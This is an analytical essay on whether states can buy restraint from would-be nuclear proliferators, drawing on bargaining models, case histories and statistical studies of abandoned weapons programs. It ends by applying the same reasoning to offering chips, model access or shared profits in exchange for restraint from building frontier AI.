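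A state that cannot tell bluffers from serious builders has to make every claimant the same offer. If it offers the ordinary share, it gets 7.0 from a bluffer and 5.2 from a serious builder. If it offers 0.40, it gets 6.0 from either. Offering 0.40 is better on average when more than five in nine claimants are serious.

Refusing a deal can also lead other states to seek nuclear weapons if the rival then builds a bomb. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, a handful of states considered or pursued nuclear weapons, as the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2024) recalls in *Playing With Proliferation*. A government worried about imitators should compare their expected number with the expected number of states that would react to a nuclear-armed neighbor. If the government loses 1.0 from each state in either group, the deal is still worthwhile as long as the expected number of imitators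 exceeds the expected number of reacting states by less than 0.5.

### Paying a state that was never serious

Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, examine what happens when the paying state doesn't know how much its rival wants the bomb. In their model, the potential builder is either "motivated" and values having nuclear weapons, or "normal" and gets nothing from keeping them. The builder knows its own type and decides whether to arm, but the paying state sees neither the type nor the decision. The paying state can attack or offer a payment in return for verified disarmament, and it suffers only if a motivated state keeps its weapons.

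One result against the objection is that a state cannot profit from arming with certainty in order to sell its weapons. If it knew an offer was coming, it would do better to stay unarmed, take the payment and save the cost of the program. The paying state can work this out too, so it would offer nothing.

The paying state makes offers only when it is unsure whether the other state has armed. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, the other state is equally likely to be motivated or not, and a motivated state values its weapons at 0.2. The paying state loses 0.3 if it attacks an armed state, 0.1 if it attacks an unarmed one, and 0.6 if a motivated state keeps its weapons. In the outcome with offers, the other state arms half the time. The paying state sometimes attacks and sometimes offers 0.2, and it loses 0.2 on average either way.

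Because the paying state can't tell the types apart, half of its offers go to normal states, which would have disarmed for nothing. This is the kind of exploitation the objection predicts. But a state that leaves its program in doubt also risks being attacked. If the builder loses 0.1 in a war and the paying state attacks a quarter of the time, a normal state gains about 0.125 on average by leaving its program in doubt. If the paying state attacked more than two thirds of the time, a normal state would do better to let inspectors in and ask for nothing.

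The model has only one potential builder, so it doesn't show how a payment affects other states. A payment would encourage others to threaten to build only if they learned something from it that applied to them, such as how much the paying state fears new nuclear powers in general. Benson and Wen's cases suggest that this fear varies from country to country. In the early and mid-1990s the United States made offers to North Korea but apparently none to India, which in their account wanted the bomb more and was less of a worry to the United States. An Indian official would have learned little from the offers to North Korea about whether India could expect one. Their view that North Korea valued the bomb less than India did is harder to accept, given how much North Korea later endured to keep its arsenal.

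### Building latency in order to sell it

A state without a credible threat could try to create one. In the example, a state whose weapon would cost 2.0 could spend 1.1 on nuclear plants, which would lower the remaining cost to 0.9. It would then receive 4.0 from a deal instead of 3.0. That gain of 1.0 is less than the 1.1 it spent, so the plants would lose money if built for bargaining alone. But if electricity or fuel sales recovered even a fifth of the spending, the state would come out ahead.

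This fits how states seem to behave. In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) accepts that countries do not start expensive nuclear projects just to have something to trade. They build for other reasons, then find that the program gives them influence over the United States.

In his theory, that influence is greatest at the middle level of latency described earlier, around the point where a state first becomes able to make plutonium or enriched uranium. The main cases in his work are these:

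| State and period | Nuclear capability | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | Developing reprocessing | A share in control of NATO's nuclear forces | A permanent seat on NATO's nuclear planning group, but no control |
| Japan, 1960s | Developing reprocessing | Firmer American protection and the return of Okinawa | Both |
| South Korea, 1970s | No source of bomb material | New security commitments | American pressure to cancel its reprocessing plant |
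| North Korea, 1994 | Newly able to make plutonium | Energy and better relations | The Agreed Framework |
| Iran, 2010 to 2015 | Large-scale enrichment | Sanctions relief | Relief, in return for deep cuts and intrusive inspections |

Five cases are too few to establish a curve, and Iran fits it only loosely because it won a large concession even though its program was advanced. Volpe's explanation is that Iran had to give up much more than North Korea did to make its promise believable.

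If the theory is roughly right, only a limited number of states could imitate North Korea's strategy. According to *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015), only a few dozen states have ever built enrichment or reprocessing plants. Japan took eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running with foreign help, and Iran took seventeen with much less help. A government that copied North Korea would probably have to wait a decade for results, which would give foreign intelligence agencies time to notice.

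In 1975 the CIA predicted that more states would use their ability to build a bomb as a bargaining tool. Volpe calls the forecast prescient, but his lists do not show that such bargaining became more frequent. He names five allies that had bargained this way by 1975 and six countries that did so over the next four decades.

### Who has cited whose deal

Saudi Arabia is the closest to a direct example of imitation. In 2015, the year of the Iran deal, it promised to match Iran's enrichment capability. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) interprets this as an attempt to get a defense treaty and conventional weapons from the United States. The Saudis could point out that the deal let Iran continue enriching. But they would have had reason to worry about Iranian centrifuges even if Iran had received no concessions.

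Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible, and he made a similar threat in 2023. Concessions that kept Iran from building a bomb would remove the stated reason for a Saudi one.

South Korea made a similar threat in January 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that the country might need nuclear weapons. That April, the United States agreed to regular consultations on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe 2024) describes the result as an exchange of assurances. Saudi Arabia's crown prince repeated his own threat that September, but he had been making it since 2018, so Yoon's example is unlikely to have prompted it.

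Both countries have since moved closer to enrichment. After President Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025, the White House said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The MIT Center for International Studies calls this a notable departure from earlier American policy. Formal negotiations on the two presidents' agreements began in June 2026, as Park (2026) reports in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*.

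Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the agreement opens a path to enrichment of up to 20 percent. It does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights to look for undeclared nuclear work. The day after the signing, Trump said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, a condition not in the text. On December 3, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month. Enrichment would still have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense.

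Four days after the signing, an editorial in The Korea Times, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), argued that if Saudi Arabia could be considered for enrichment, the United States had no good reason to restrict South Korea. A South Korean commentary translated by Watching America as *Approving Saudi Uranium Enrichment and Imposing Tariffs* complained that the Saudi approval came while South Korea's own talks with Washington had stalled.

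This is good evidence for the second step of the objection, since people in one country were openly using another's deal to ask for more, but it is much weaker evidence for the third. South Korea's demand had already complicated the negotiations that ended in 2015, as Duyeon Kim (2015) recounts in *Decoding the U.S.-South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The White House had also endorsed the process about eight months before the Saudi signing. The newspaper did not threaten a bomb, but stressed that Lee rejects one and based its case on South Korea's record of compliance.

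Threats might have hurt South Korea's case. Former American official Eliot Kang warned in June that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Ellen Kim, in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, advises South Korea to distinguish itself from Saudi Arabia by emphasizing that it accepts inspections.

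A request based on fairness can burden the paying state as much as one based on a threat. The state can refuse a claimant that would never build, but an ally can punish a refusal, for instance by cooperating less on trade or defense. In 2024 Volpe warned that American support for Saudi enrichment would bring a wave of similar demands, from South Korea and perhaps Poland. He also expected that Saudi Arabia would be able to ask for more once it had the technology.

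### Ways to discourage imitators

States would have less to gain from threatening to build if every state were offered the same concessions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already offers its members the same basic bargain, and a government could refuse to go beyond it for anyone. But it is hard to choose how much to offer. The ordinary share of 0.30 doesn't stop a serious builder. Offering 0.40 to everyone leaves the conceding state 0.8 better off for each serious builder but 1.0 worse off for each country that was never going to build.

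Uniform conditions are also hard to maintain. The United Arab Emirates legally renounced enrichment and reprocessing, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, while Saudi Arabia insisted on keeping the right to enrich. The Emirates' agreement with the United States entitles them to ask for terms as good as any that Washington later gives another state in the Middle East. Such a clause reassures the first state to sign, but it makes every later exception harder to grant because the first state can ask for the same terms.

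Combining payment with punishment, as Volpe's dissertation recommends, makes threatening to build less attractive. In the example, a bluffer gains 1.0 from a successful demand, so only a penalty larger than that would deter it. But a serious builder gains only 0.9 from building instead of accepting the ordinary share, so the same penalty, if certain to fall on both, would stop the serious builder too, and no payment would be needed. The combination is more useful when punishment can deter states from starting a program but cannot stop one already under way, which is roughly what Miller found about sanctions. A state tempted to copy Iran also has to consider the years of sanctions and two wars that Iran suffered.

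Secrecy could keep onlookers from learning what concessions a threat can win. In the 1960s, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, privately linked his country's nuclear future to the return of Okinawa. The return was public, but its connection with nuclear restraint was much less visible. Terms are harder to conceal when a legislature has to approve them. The Saudi agreement came with two confidential letters, which the Arms Control Association thinks probably contain details about enrichment. South Korean newspapers still cited the deal within days. Onlookers who know that secret terms exist may also overestimate how generous they are.

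Another answer is Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower collusion, summarized in the reviews in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). In this theory, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint, for example by letting its own allies arm. Most countries then complied voluntarily because they expected the superpowers to restrain their neighbors too.

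Collusion between the superpowers weakens imitation because a state that one of them refuses cannot take its threat to the other for a better offer. It also reduces the number of states that want a bomb in case a neighbor gets one. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, objects that Coe and Vaynman give too little weight to the wider Cold War. He thinks Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and the growing balance between the two arsenals did more to bring the superpowers together. He adds that both governments put their larger strategic aims ahead of non-proliferation when those goals conflicted.

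Saudi Arabia has invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors, and its officials often mention the possibility of moving closer to Moscow or Beijing. Volpe attributes Saudi bargaining power mostly to these alternatives, along with oil and arms purchases, since the country has almost no nuclear latency. If a state in that position expected Russia or China to make concessions, an American refusal to do so would do little to discourage it from threatening to build weapons.

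## What the record of abandoned programs shows

The bargains with North Korea and Iran are famous partly because they are unusual. Most states that considered building a nuclear bomb gave up the idea much more quietly, often without a signed deal. If concessions are a good way to stop weapons programs, the history of those states should show it.

### How many states have stopped

The number of countries that have started a weapons program depends on what counts as starting. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. The count of launched programs is not quite settled, since a second summary of the same paper puts it at 16.

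Only one of the ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons, South Africa, has given them up. If we assume that every country without a bomb has stopped trying, 22 of the 31 countries that explored nuclear weapons gave up (71 percent), as did 8 of the 17 that launched programs (47 percent). The first rate is higher because it includes 14 countries that looked into the idea and went no further. Some of them may have done little more than commission a study before losing interest, and would have needed no concession to stop.

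The Belfer Center's *Deproliferation Dynamics*, an announcement for a seminar on why states give up weapons programs, gives a ratio of three states that abandoned a program to every one that completed it. Bleek's wider count puts the ratio at a little over two to one.

Deciding when a program has stopped is also hard. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* distinguishes nuclear reversal from hedging, a position between pursuing a weapon and rolling a program back. A hedging state keeps the capacity to build a weapon and can later resume the effort. India suspended its pursuit of weapons for a time under American inducements, as Mehta (2020) recounts in *Delaying Doomsday*, but became a full nuclear power in 1998. A researcher counting abandoned programs during the suspension would have recorded a success. Mehta's chapter on Iran ends with the country renouncing its nuclear ambitions in 2015, which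 looks much less final now.

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics follows programs year by year to avoid judging them only by how they ended. The study uses data on 254 nuclear facilities and counts a roll-back in any year when a state's enrichment or reprocessing capacity falls. This captures partial steps, such as Iran's temporary freeze in 2003. Oddly, it also means that the United States has the most roll-back years of any country, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan have none, although all three gave up the warheads on their soil.

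| Dataset | What counts as a program | What counts as stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek, wide definition | Exploring the possibility of a weapons program | Ending the effort | 31 states, of which 22 stopped |
| Bleek, narrow definition | Launching a weapons program | Ending the effort | 17 states, of which 8 stopped |
| Debs and Monteiro | A nuclear program with a military side | Ending it without a bomb | More than two dozen states, of which 10 got the bomb |
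| Petrovics | An active or exploratory weapons program | Any yearly fall in enrichment or reprocessing capacity | 38 states, with 103 roll-back years |

States often abandon weapons programs before they have a bomb but hardly ever afterward. In Bleek's wider count, 21 of the 22 states that stopped never had one. Petrovics also records many roll-backs by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, but those states closed plants and kept their bombs. The rarity of disarmament is the most secure finding in the record, and it fits the model. In the main example, a deal is possible because it saves the 0.9 that the weapon would cost. A state that has already built its weapon has spent that money, so it would want the full 0.50 share that an armed state gets in return for disarming. The other state would have to concede 0.50 to an armed rival anyway, so it gains nothing by offering the same amount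 for disarmament.

### What each state was offered

| State | Program ended | Inducement | Leading rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1969 | Continued protection and a seat on NATO's nuclear planning group | Threats to withdraw that protection |
| Sweden | About 1970 | American reactor fuel and a hope of protection | Cost and opposition at home |
| South Korea | Late 1970s | Renewed troop commitments | Threats to its loans and economic aid |
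| Taiwan | 1980s | Continued American support | Coercion, helped by good intelligence |
| Argentina and Brazil | About 1990 | Better access to foreign technology | The return of civilian government |
| South Africa | 1989 to 1991 | An end to isolation | A lost threat and a new president |
| Iraq | 1991 | None | Defeat in war, followed by inspections |
| Ukraine | 1994 to 1996 | Money, reactor fuel and assurances | It could not yet use the weapons |
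| Belarus | 1996 | Assurances | It had little wish to keep the weapons |
| Libya | 2003 | Sanctions relief and recognition | Fear of invasion and a failing program |

An inducement appears in nine of the ten rows, but every row also has another explanation that might be enough. Ukraine and Belarus are a useful comparison because both inherited Soviet weapons at the same time. Ukraine negotiated at length over compensation and fuel, while Belarus, according to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, gave up its arsenal without preconditions. Both were free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. The payments to Ukraine may well have been necessary, since its government wanted more than the Belarusian one did. But if Belarus had bargained too, it would probably have been paid, and we would now be tempted to credit the payment for its disarmament.

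Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, compares North Korea, South Korea and Libya in much more detail, and finds that inducements succeeded in all three while sanctions succeeded only in South Korea. Threats and sanctions led to escalation with the two adversaries, North Korea and Libya. Reardon argues that outside offers work by strengthening domestic factions that already favor a deal, and that threats from an enemy tend to weaken those factions. This is plausible for North Korea in 1994 but less convincing for Libya, where a single ruler decided and the invasion of Iraq was hard to ignore. Because the state accepted something in all three cases, they also can't be used to estimate how often states refuse.

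Another coding of the same history leaves out most inducements. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify each state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies, and its protection from allies just before it acquired or abandoned the bomb. Protection is an inducement when an ally offers it in exchange for restraint, but the coding records only whether a state had protection, not what it gave in return.

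### South Africa

South Africa had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He ended the program, and engineers had taken the weapons apart by mid-1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted most American economic sanctions the same day.

South Africa does not appear to have traded its nuclear bombs for sanctions relief. Congress had tied the main sanctions to apartheid, and Bush lifted them because South Africa had met conditions such as releasing Nelson Mandela and repealing the central racial laws. De Klerk did not admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993, when he had nothing left to trade. A government that wanted concessions for its weapons would presumably have revealed them first and said what it wanted in return.

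De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose. In December 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw some 50,000 troops from Angola, where South African forces had been fighting, and the Cold War was ending. Others suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Both explanations fit the dates, and so does a third, that de Klerk's election brought in a president who cared more than his predecessor about ending South Africa's isolation.

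Pauly, who worked in the archives of the apartheid government, treats South Africa as a case of coercive bargaining. Once apartheid was ending, the country's leaders could expect restraint to be rewarded and no longer had to fear that sanctions would continue despite it. This explains well why South Africa joined the treaty when it did, but it doesn't show that the prospect of a reward led de Klerk to dismantle the weapons, which he might have done anyway.

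All of these changes happened within about three years, so their order does not help much in identifying the cause. A statistical study has to make the same judgment more crudely. If it matches each year's sanctions with the next year's nuclear activity, it will attribute South Africa's closure of an enrichment plant in 1990 partly to sanctions, because the country was under sanctions the year before. If it also records changes of leader, it may attribute the closure to de Klerk instead. Nuclear reversals are so few that how a study treats one case can affect its overall result.

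### What the statistical studies find

Mehta tests statistically whether rewards and punishments made states that engaged in nuclear weapons activity more likely to stop, using every such state. The rewards are political, military or economic, and the punishments are economic or military. Mehta finds significant support for a theory in which negotiators combine rewards with sanctions while military force remains possible. A change of leader and the state's relationship with the United States also affect whether inducements succeed.

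Combining rewards with threats is sensible advice, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If successful offers usually come with sanctions and a possible attack, we can't tell how well a reward would have worked alone. Mehta acknowledges the underlying difficulty, which is that few countries have ever tried to build the bomb.

Petrovics tries to separate the effects of ten policies by comparing them all at once. The data run from 1945 to 2012, and each observation is one country in one year. A form of logistic regression estimates how each policy changed the odds that the country would reduce or expand its enrichment and reprocessing capacity in the following year, adjusting for the period and the country's past behavior.

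The results for six of the policies appear below. The last column gives the adjusted odds of a roll-back, so 2 would mean that the policy doubled the odds.

| Policy | Country-years with the policy | Roll-back without it and with it | Expansion without it and with it | Adjusted odds of roll-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation | 401 | 5.1% and 12.2% | 14.1% and 15.5% | 1.8 |
| Limited defense agreement | 234 | 6.3% and 13.7% | 14.9% and 14.1% | 1.8 |
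| Foreign aid | 323 | 9.2% and 5.9% | 15.7% and 12.7% | 1.0 |
| Nuclear sanctions | 208 | 9.1% and 6.3% | 14.4% and 16.4% | 1.3 |
| Explicit military threat | 26 | 8.1% and 7.7% | 14.4% and 23.1% | 1.3 |
| Military dispute | 706 | 6.5% and 8.6% | 10.5% and 16.2% | 2.8 |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires. The estimates support this only in part. Only two figures in the last column are statistically significant, and the larger is for military disputes. Disputes also nearly double the odds of expansion, so force does look risky. But the adjusted estimates for nuclear sanctions are close to zero in both directions, and the striking figure for military threats is based on six expansions in 26 country-years.

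The estimate for nuclear cooperation is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 1.15 to 2.8, so the true effect could be very small or as large as the one for military disputes.

A more serious problem with the sample is that at least 32 of the 77 roll-back years behind the table's raw percentages must belong to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, since the whole dataset contains only 45 roll-back years outside those five. The United States, for example, closed plants because it had more plutonium than it needed for its warheads. If such a country also trades reactors with its allies, its roll-back years will make it look as if civil nuclear cooperation leads states to roll back weapons programs.

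An earlier version, Petrovics (2018), left out the five states and estimated that nuclear cooperation multiplied the odds of a roll-back by 6.4 and diplomatic engagement by 9.2. In the later version, these figures fall to 1.8 and about 1.15. Sanctions seemed to multiply the odds of expansion by 3.7 in the earlier version, but that effect almost disappears in the later one. It is somewhat reassuring that cooperation raises the odds of a roll-back in both versions, but the size of the effect is unreliable because it shrank so much when the model and sample changed.

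A country's fading interest in the bomb may also lead to an agreement, since suppliers prefer to sign with countries that are losing interest. Comparing one year's policy with the next year's behavior does not rule this out if the loss of interest takes several years.

Even at face value, the effects are modest. Petrovics estimates that a cooperative package would have raised the odds of a roll-back in Iran in 2005 by a little more than 40 percent. If the chance was otherwise 8 percent a year, the average in the sample, the package would have raised it to about 11 percent. The result on foreign aid may be more useful to a negotiator. Aid did not increase roll-back, which Petrovics attributes to aid being a payoff without a lasting commitment. This fits the model's reasoning about lump sums, although the estimate is too imprecise to prove it.

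### Guarantees and technology

The statistical case for security guarantees looks somewhat better. In their introduction to a collection of quantitative studies, Gartzke and Kroenig report that Bleek and Lorber (2014) found support for the idea that guarantees reduce the incentive to develop nuclear weapons. States that receive guarantees also tend to face dangerous enemies, which by itself should make them want the bomb more. If they are still less likely to seek it, guarantees may have a larger effect than a simple comparison of states with and without them suggests.

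However, a yes-or-no measure of guarantees misses much of what allies care about. South Korea began and ended its weapons program under the same defense treaty. In Petrovics's figures, roll-back was about twice as common in years with a limited defense agreement, but the adjusted effect is not statistically significant.

Findings about nuclear technology conflict more directly. Brown and Kaplow, in the same collection, find that the IAEA's technical cooperation makes proliferation more likely. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that states with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that such programs create political obstacles to building a bomb. Petrovics finds that civil nuclear agreements help reverse weapons programs.

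These results can be compatible because each concerns a different decision. Technical help might tempt an undecided country, while a country with a large power industry would lose more if its suppliers cut it off. A state that already has a weapons program and signs a civil agreement must usually admit inspectors. Latency seems to have a similarly mixed effect. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), who model starting, acquiring and reversing as separate steps, find that latency makes both pursuit and acquisition more likely. Volpe's cases show that it also gives a state something to trade for concessions.

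All of these studies combine countries from very different periods. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) questions the usual assumption that the causes of proliferation have stayed the same since 1945. Technology has become easier to obtain, the Cold War has ended, and most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not exist when the first programs began. An inducement's success with an American ally in 1965 may be weak evidence that it would have worked on an American enemy in 2005.

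The evidence is therefore enough to reject the claim that rewards never work, and it moderately supports the view that lasting commitments work better than one-off payments. It is too weak to show what share of programs were abandoned because of inducements. Levite credits the United States with much of the restraint since the 1960s, but the political climate he has in mind included both pressure and rewards.

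### The programs that never began

Studies of weapons programs also miss the cases where a policy worked early enough to prevent one. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* makes this argument about the threat of sanctions. If the countries with the most to lose from sanctions never start a program, researchers see only the countries that sanctions cannot hurt much, and sanctions look useless.

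Judging sanctions only by the programs that states started can be misleading, as the running example shows. Suppose ten states are in the builder's position and each receives the ordinary share of 0.30, so that restraint is worth 3.0 and building is worth 3.9 without sanctions. Sanctions would take 0.05 per period from five of the states after they arm, and 0.15 from the other five, which trade more. The threat of sanctions lowers the value of building to 3.45 for the states that trade less and to 2.55 for those that trade more. The five that trade more therefore never start, while the other five build and keep their programs despite the sanctions. A researcher who studies those five programs will find that sanctions failed every time, even though the threat prevented half of the programs that states would otherwise have started.

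Miller's evidence that the threat of sanctions deters weapons programs is that states began fewer of them after the late 1970s, when Congress had made the threat credible, and that states dependent on the United States were more likely to hold back. The timing is suggestive, but other things changed in the same years, including tighter controls on nuclear exports and growing treaty membership. Dependent states also receive more from the United States, so satisfaction with what they already have, rather than fear of sanctions, could explain some of their restraint.

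The same problem arises with inducements. In the main example, the paying state offers 0.40 from the first period and its rival never starts building. Suppose it faces ten such rivals and buys off eight from the first period, but misjudges the costs of the other two and offers them too little. Both start programs. The state then raises its offer, and one accepts while the other finishes its bomb. Payments worked with nine of the ten rivals, but a dataset of programs would show one success in two attempts because it would omit the eight rivals that never started one.

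Concessions should be easier for researchers to trace than successful threats, which never have to be carried out. Because a concession has to be delivered, even a quiet deal leaves behind troops, loans or reactor contracts, but governments seldom record that these were payments for nuclear restraint. Counting every protected ally as a success would overstate how often concessions work, because many of these allies would not have built a bomb anyway. In Benson and Wen's model, half of the offers go to states that would have disarmed for nothing, which suggests how large that error could be. Levite stresses in a 2019 chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment that research on nuclear reversal depends on good primary records. For quiet deals, these are mostly diplomatic archives.

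Spaniel tries to detect such concessions without finding the deals themselves. If the ability to build a bomb gives a country bargaining power, other states should give way to it more often, even though it has no weapon. In his regression on military disputes, the outcome is whether the target responded with force, and the main explanatory variable is nuclear proficiency, an estimate of how capable a country was of building the bomb. He presents the results as evidence that proficiency has coercive power. He also runs a version in which the effect can rise and then fall, as it should if Volpe is right that a middling level of latency is the most useful.

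The test avoids the worst of the selection problem because it includes countries that never started a weapons program. But failing to fight back is fairly indirect evidence of a concession. The target may have thought the dispute too small to matter, or may have feared the other country's ordinary army, since countries that could build a bomb tend to be industrial powers. The outcome also doesn't show whether the proficient state held back from building in return. The result therefore supports the idea that potential power has some value, but it doesn't show how often countries have made concessions to keep a rival from building weapons.

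## Offering access to AI and a share of its benefits

A state that leads in frontier AI can offer concessions that no nuclear power could. It can supply chips for training AI systems, let foreigners use its best models, or share the income from them. A rival, or a smaller country with ambitions of its own, might accept some of these in return for not developing frontier AI itself.

Unlike a bomb, frontier AI earns money. Suppose that in the main example, building it would also bring the builder new income worth 0.05 in every later period. The concession needed for restraint then rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the most the conceding state will offer, and any larger income makes a deal impossible. But if the leading state lets the other country use its AI, and that access brings in the same income, the concession needed falls back to 0.40. Access may also be easy for the leading state to provide,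 since serving one more user takes only some computing power.

### What a leading state can offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts ways of sharing AI's benefits into three groups. A state can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can give access to finished systems. Or it can share the financial proceeds, through cash payments, stock in AI companies or an international fund.

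A government that offers a rival a concession in exchange for not building weapons has to consider whether it could take the concession back, and whether the concession would help the rival build those weapons.

| Concession | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help the receiver build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the receiver | Future deliveries only | Yes, directly |
| Computing power rented over the internet | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the provider blocks large training runs |
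| Training methods and expertise | No | Yes |
| Use of a model that stays on the giver's computers | Yes, at once | A little |
| A copy of the model itself | No | Yes |
| Money | Future payments only | Only if the receiver spends it on AI |

Letting the rival use a model that stays on the giver's computers does best on both counts. The giver can also offer an older model, limit how fast it runs, or restrict it to a field such as medicine. But a country that has built its hospitals and ministries around a foreign model has to worry that the owner will switch it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use this dependence to force policies on the receiver. The giver's control over the model makes the concession safe to give but risky to accept, particularly for a country that has let its own AI industry decline in return.

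All these transfers count as benefit-sharing in the broad sense. Some are also power-sharing, because they change the balance of power between giver and receiver. A vote on how the leading state uses its most advanced systems would change that balance, as would a copy of those systems, while cheap access to a medical model would leave it roughly the same. The line is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable grant of money would also shift power.

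### Why an offer may be worth less than it seems

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties, all of which affect a bargain over restraint. One is that sharing may be redundant, since promising a country access gives it nothing new if it can already buy access to good AI or download a capable model for free. To use access as an incentive, the leading state would have to withhold it from countries that refuse the deal, so the offer would work like sanctions relief rather than a gift.

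Sharing may also be intractable, because governments and companies are reluctant to give up money. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to a nonprofit, but later planned to drop the cap to attract investment. Given such cases, a country asked to give up its own AI program for a share of future profits would have reason to doubt that it would receive that share.

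The remaining difficulties concern power. Sharing can put dangerous systems in more hands or bring more competitors into the race. Strategic rivalry makes leading states unwilling to share, especially when AI matters most to their security, which is also when restraint would require the greatest sacrifice. A strong state can also use sharing to coerce a weak one, for instance by restricting a technology that would have spread anyway and then offering to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions.

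The most developed proposals are uncomfortably close to that last tactic. In *Chips for Peace*, which borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member states commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and together keeping dangerous capabilities away from non-members. Subsidized access to models, computing capacity for running them, and cash would compensate members for the burden of regulation. A state that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced chips and software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly proposes that only countries with certified regulation be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

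Neither plan requires every member to give up frontier AI. A member could keep developing it under common safety rules, which is a much smaller sacrifice and should require smaller concessions in return. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and models, and admits that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. The threat of exclusion depends on the United States and its allies controlling the chip supply, so it weakens as China learns to make its own chips.

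*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that benefit-sharing schemes are likely to reinforce American and Chinese power. It points to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research and often received little in return. This matters for the bargain as well as for fairness, because governments that expect the same treatment will give less weight to what they are promised.

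### What restraint would cost a middle power

Nobody knows what figures to use in the price formula for frontier AI, but some are easier to guess for a middle power than for China.

The cost of building is high and rising. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, tens of millions of advanced chips and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Nobody has converted these dollars into the model's k, but k is probably large for most middle powers, and the main example needs no extra payment when k is above 1.8.

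The power shift is probably small too, because a latecomer's system would trail the leaders'. If frontier AI raised a middle power's chance of prevailing from 40 to only 45 percent, the formula would put the concession needed to buy it off at 0.25, below the ordinary share of 0.30. Secrecy would also be difficult. According to Belfield, one to three companies control each of many steps in the AI supply chain, while the sensitive goods on the nuclear export lists each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country that imports hundreds of thousands of chips can hardly hide them, though better algorithms or training spread over many small sites could change this.

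So a leading state may not need to offer most middle powers concessions in exchange for restraint. The terms they can get depend more on their markets, their electricity and their ability to turn to another supplier than on any restraint they could offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand good terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. The Carnegie Endowment proposed in 2025 that Washington use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", which matter for the side they take rather than for any frontier AI they might build. The closest proposal to buying restraint comes from CNAS (2025), which recommends that the United States support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power.

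### What restraint would cost China

A state that has already paid for its nuclear bomb is hard to buy off. China is already building advanced AI, but stopping would still save it money because AI developers have to keep spending to stay at the frontier.

Suppose that staying at the frontier costs 0.09 in every period, which has the same present value as the one-off 0.9 in the main example. Suppose also that a state that stops spending loses its advantage one period later. A rival already at the frontier then receives 0.50 but keeps only 0.41 after its costs. It would stop for any steady share above 0.41, and the leading state would concede up to 0.50, so the room for a deal is wider than in the main example. This result depends on old systems losing their value quickly. If last year's model still confers most of the advantage, the rival saves less by stopping.

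The bigger problem is the size of the power shift. The table again uses the one-off cost of 0.9, this time for a leading state that cannot credibly threaten to attack. That lack of a credible threat is a reasonable assumption against a nuclear-armed country. If war would cost the leading state 0.5 per period instead of 0.2, no power shift would be large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

| Builder's chance of prevailing with frontier AI | Price of restraint | Most the leading state would concede |
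|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

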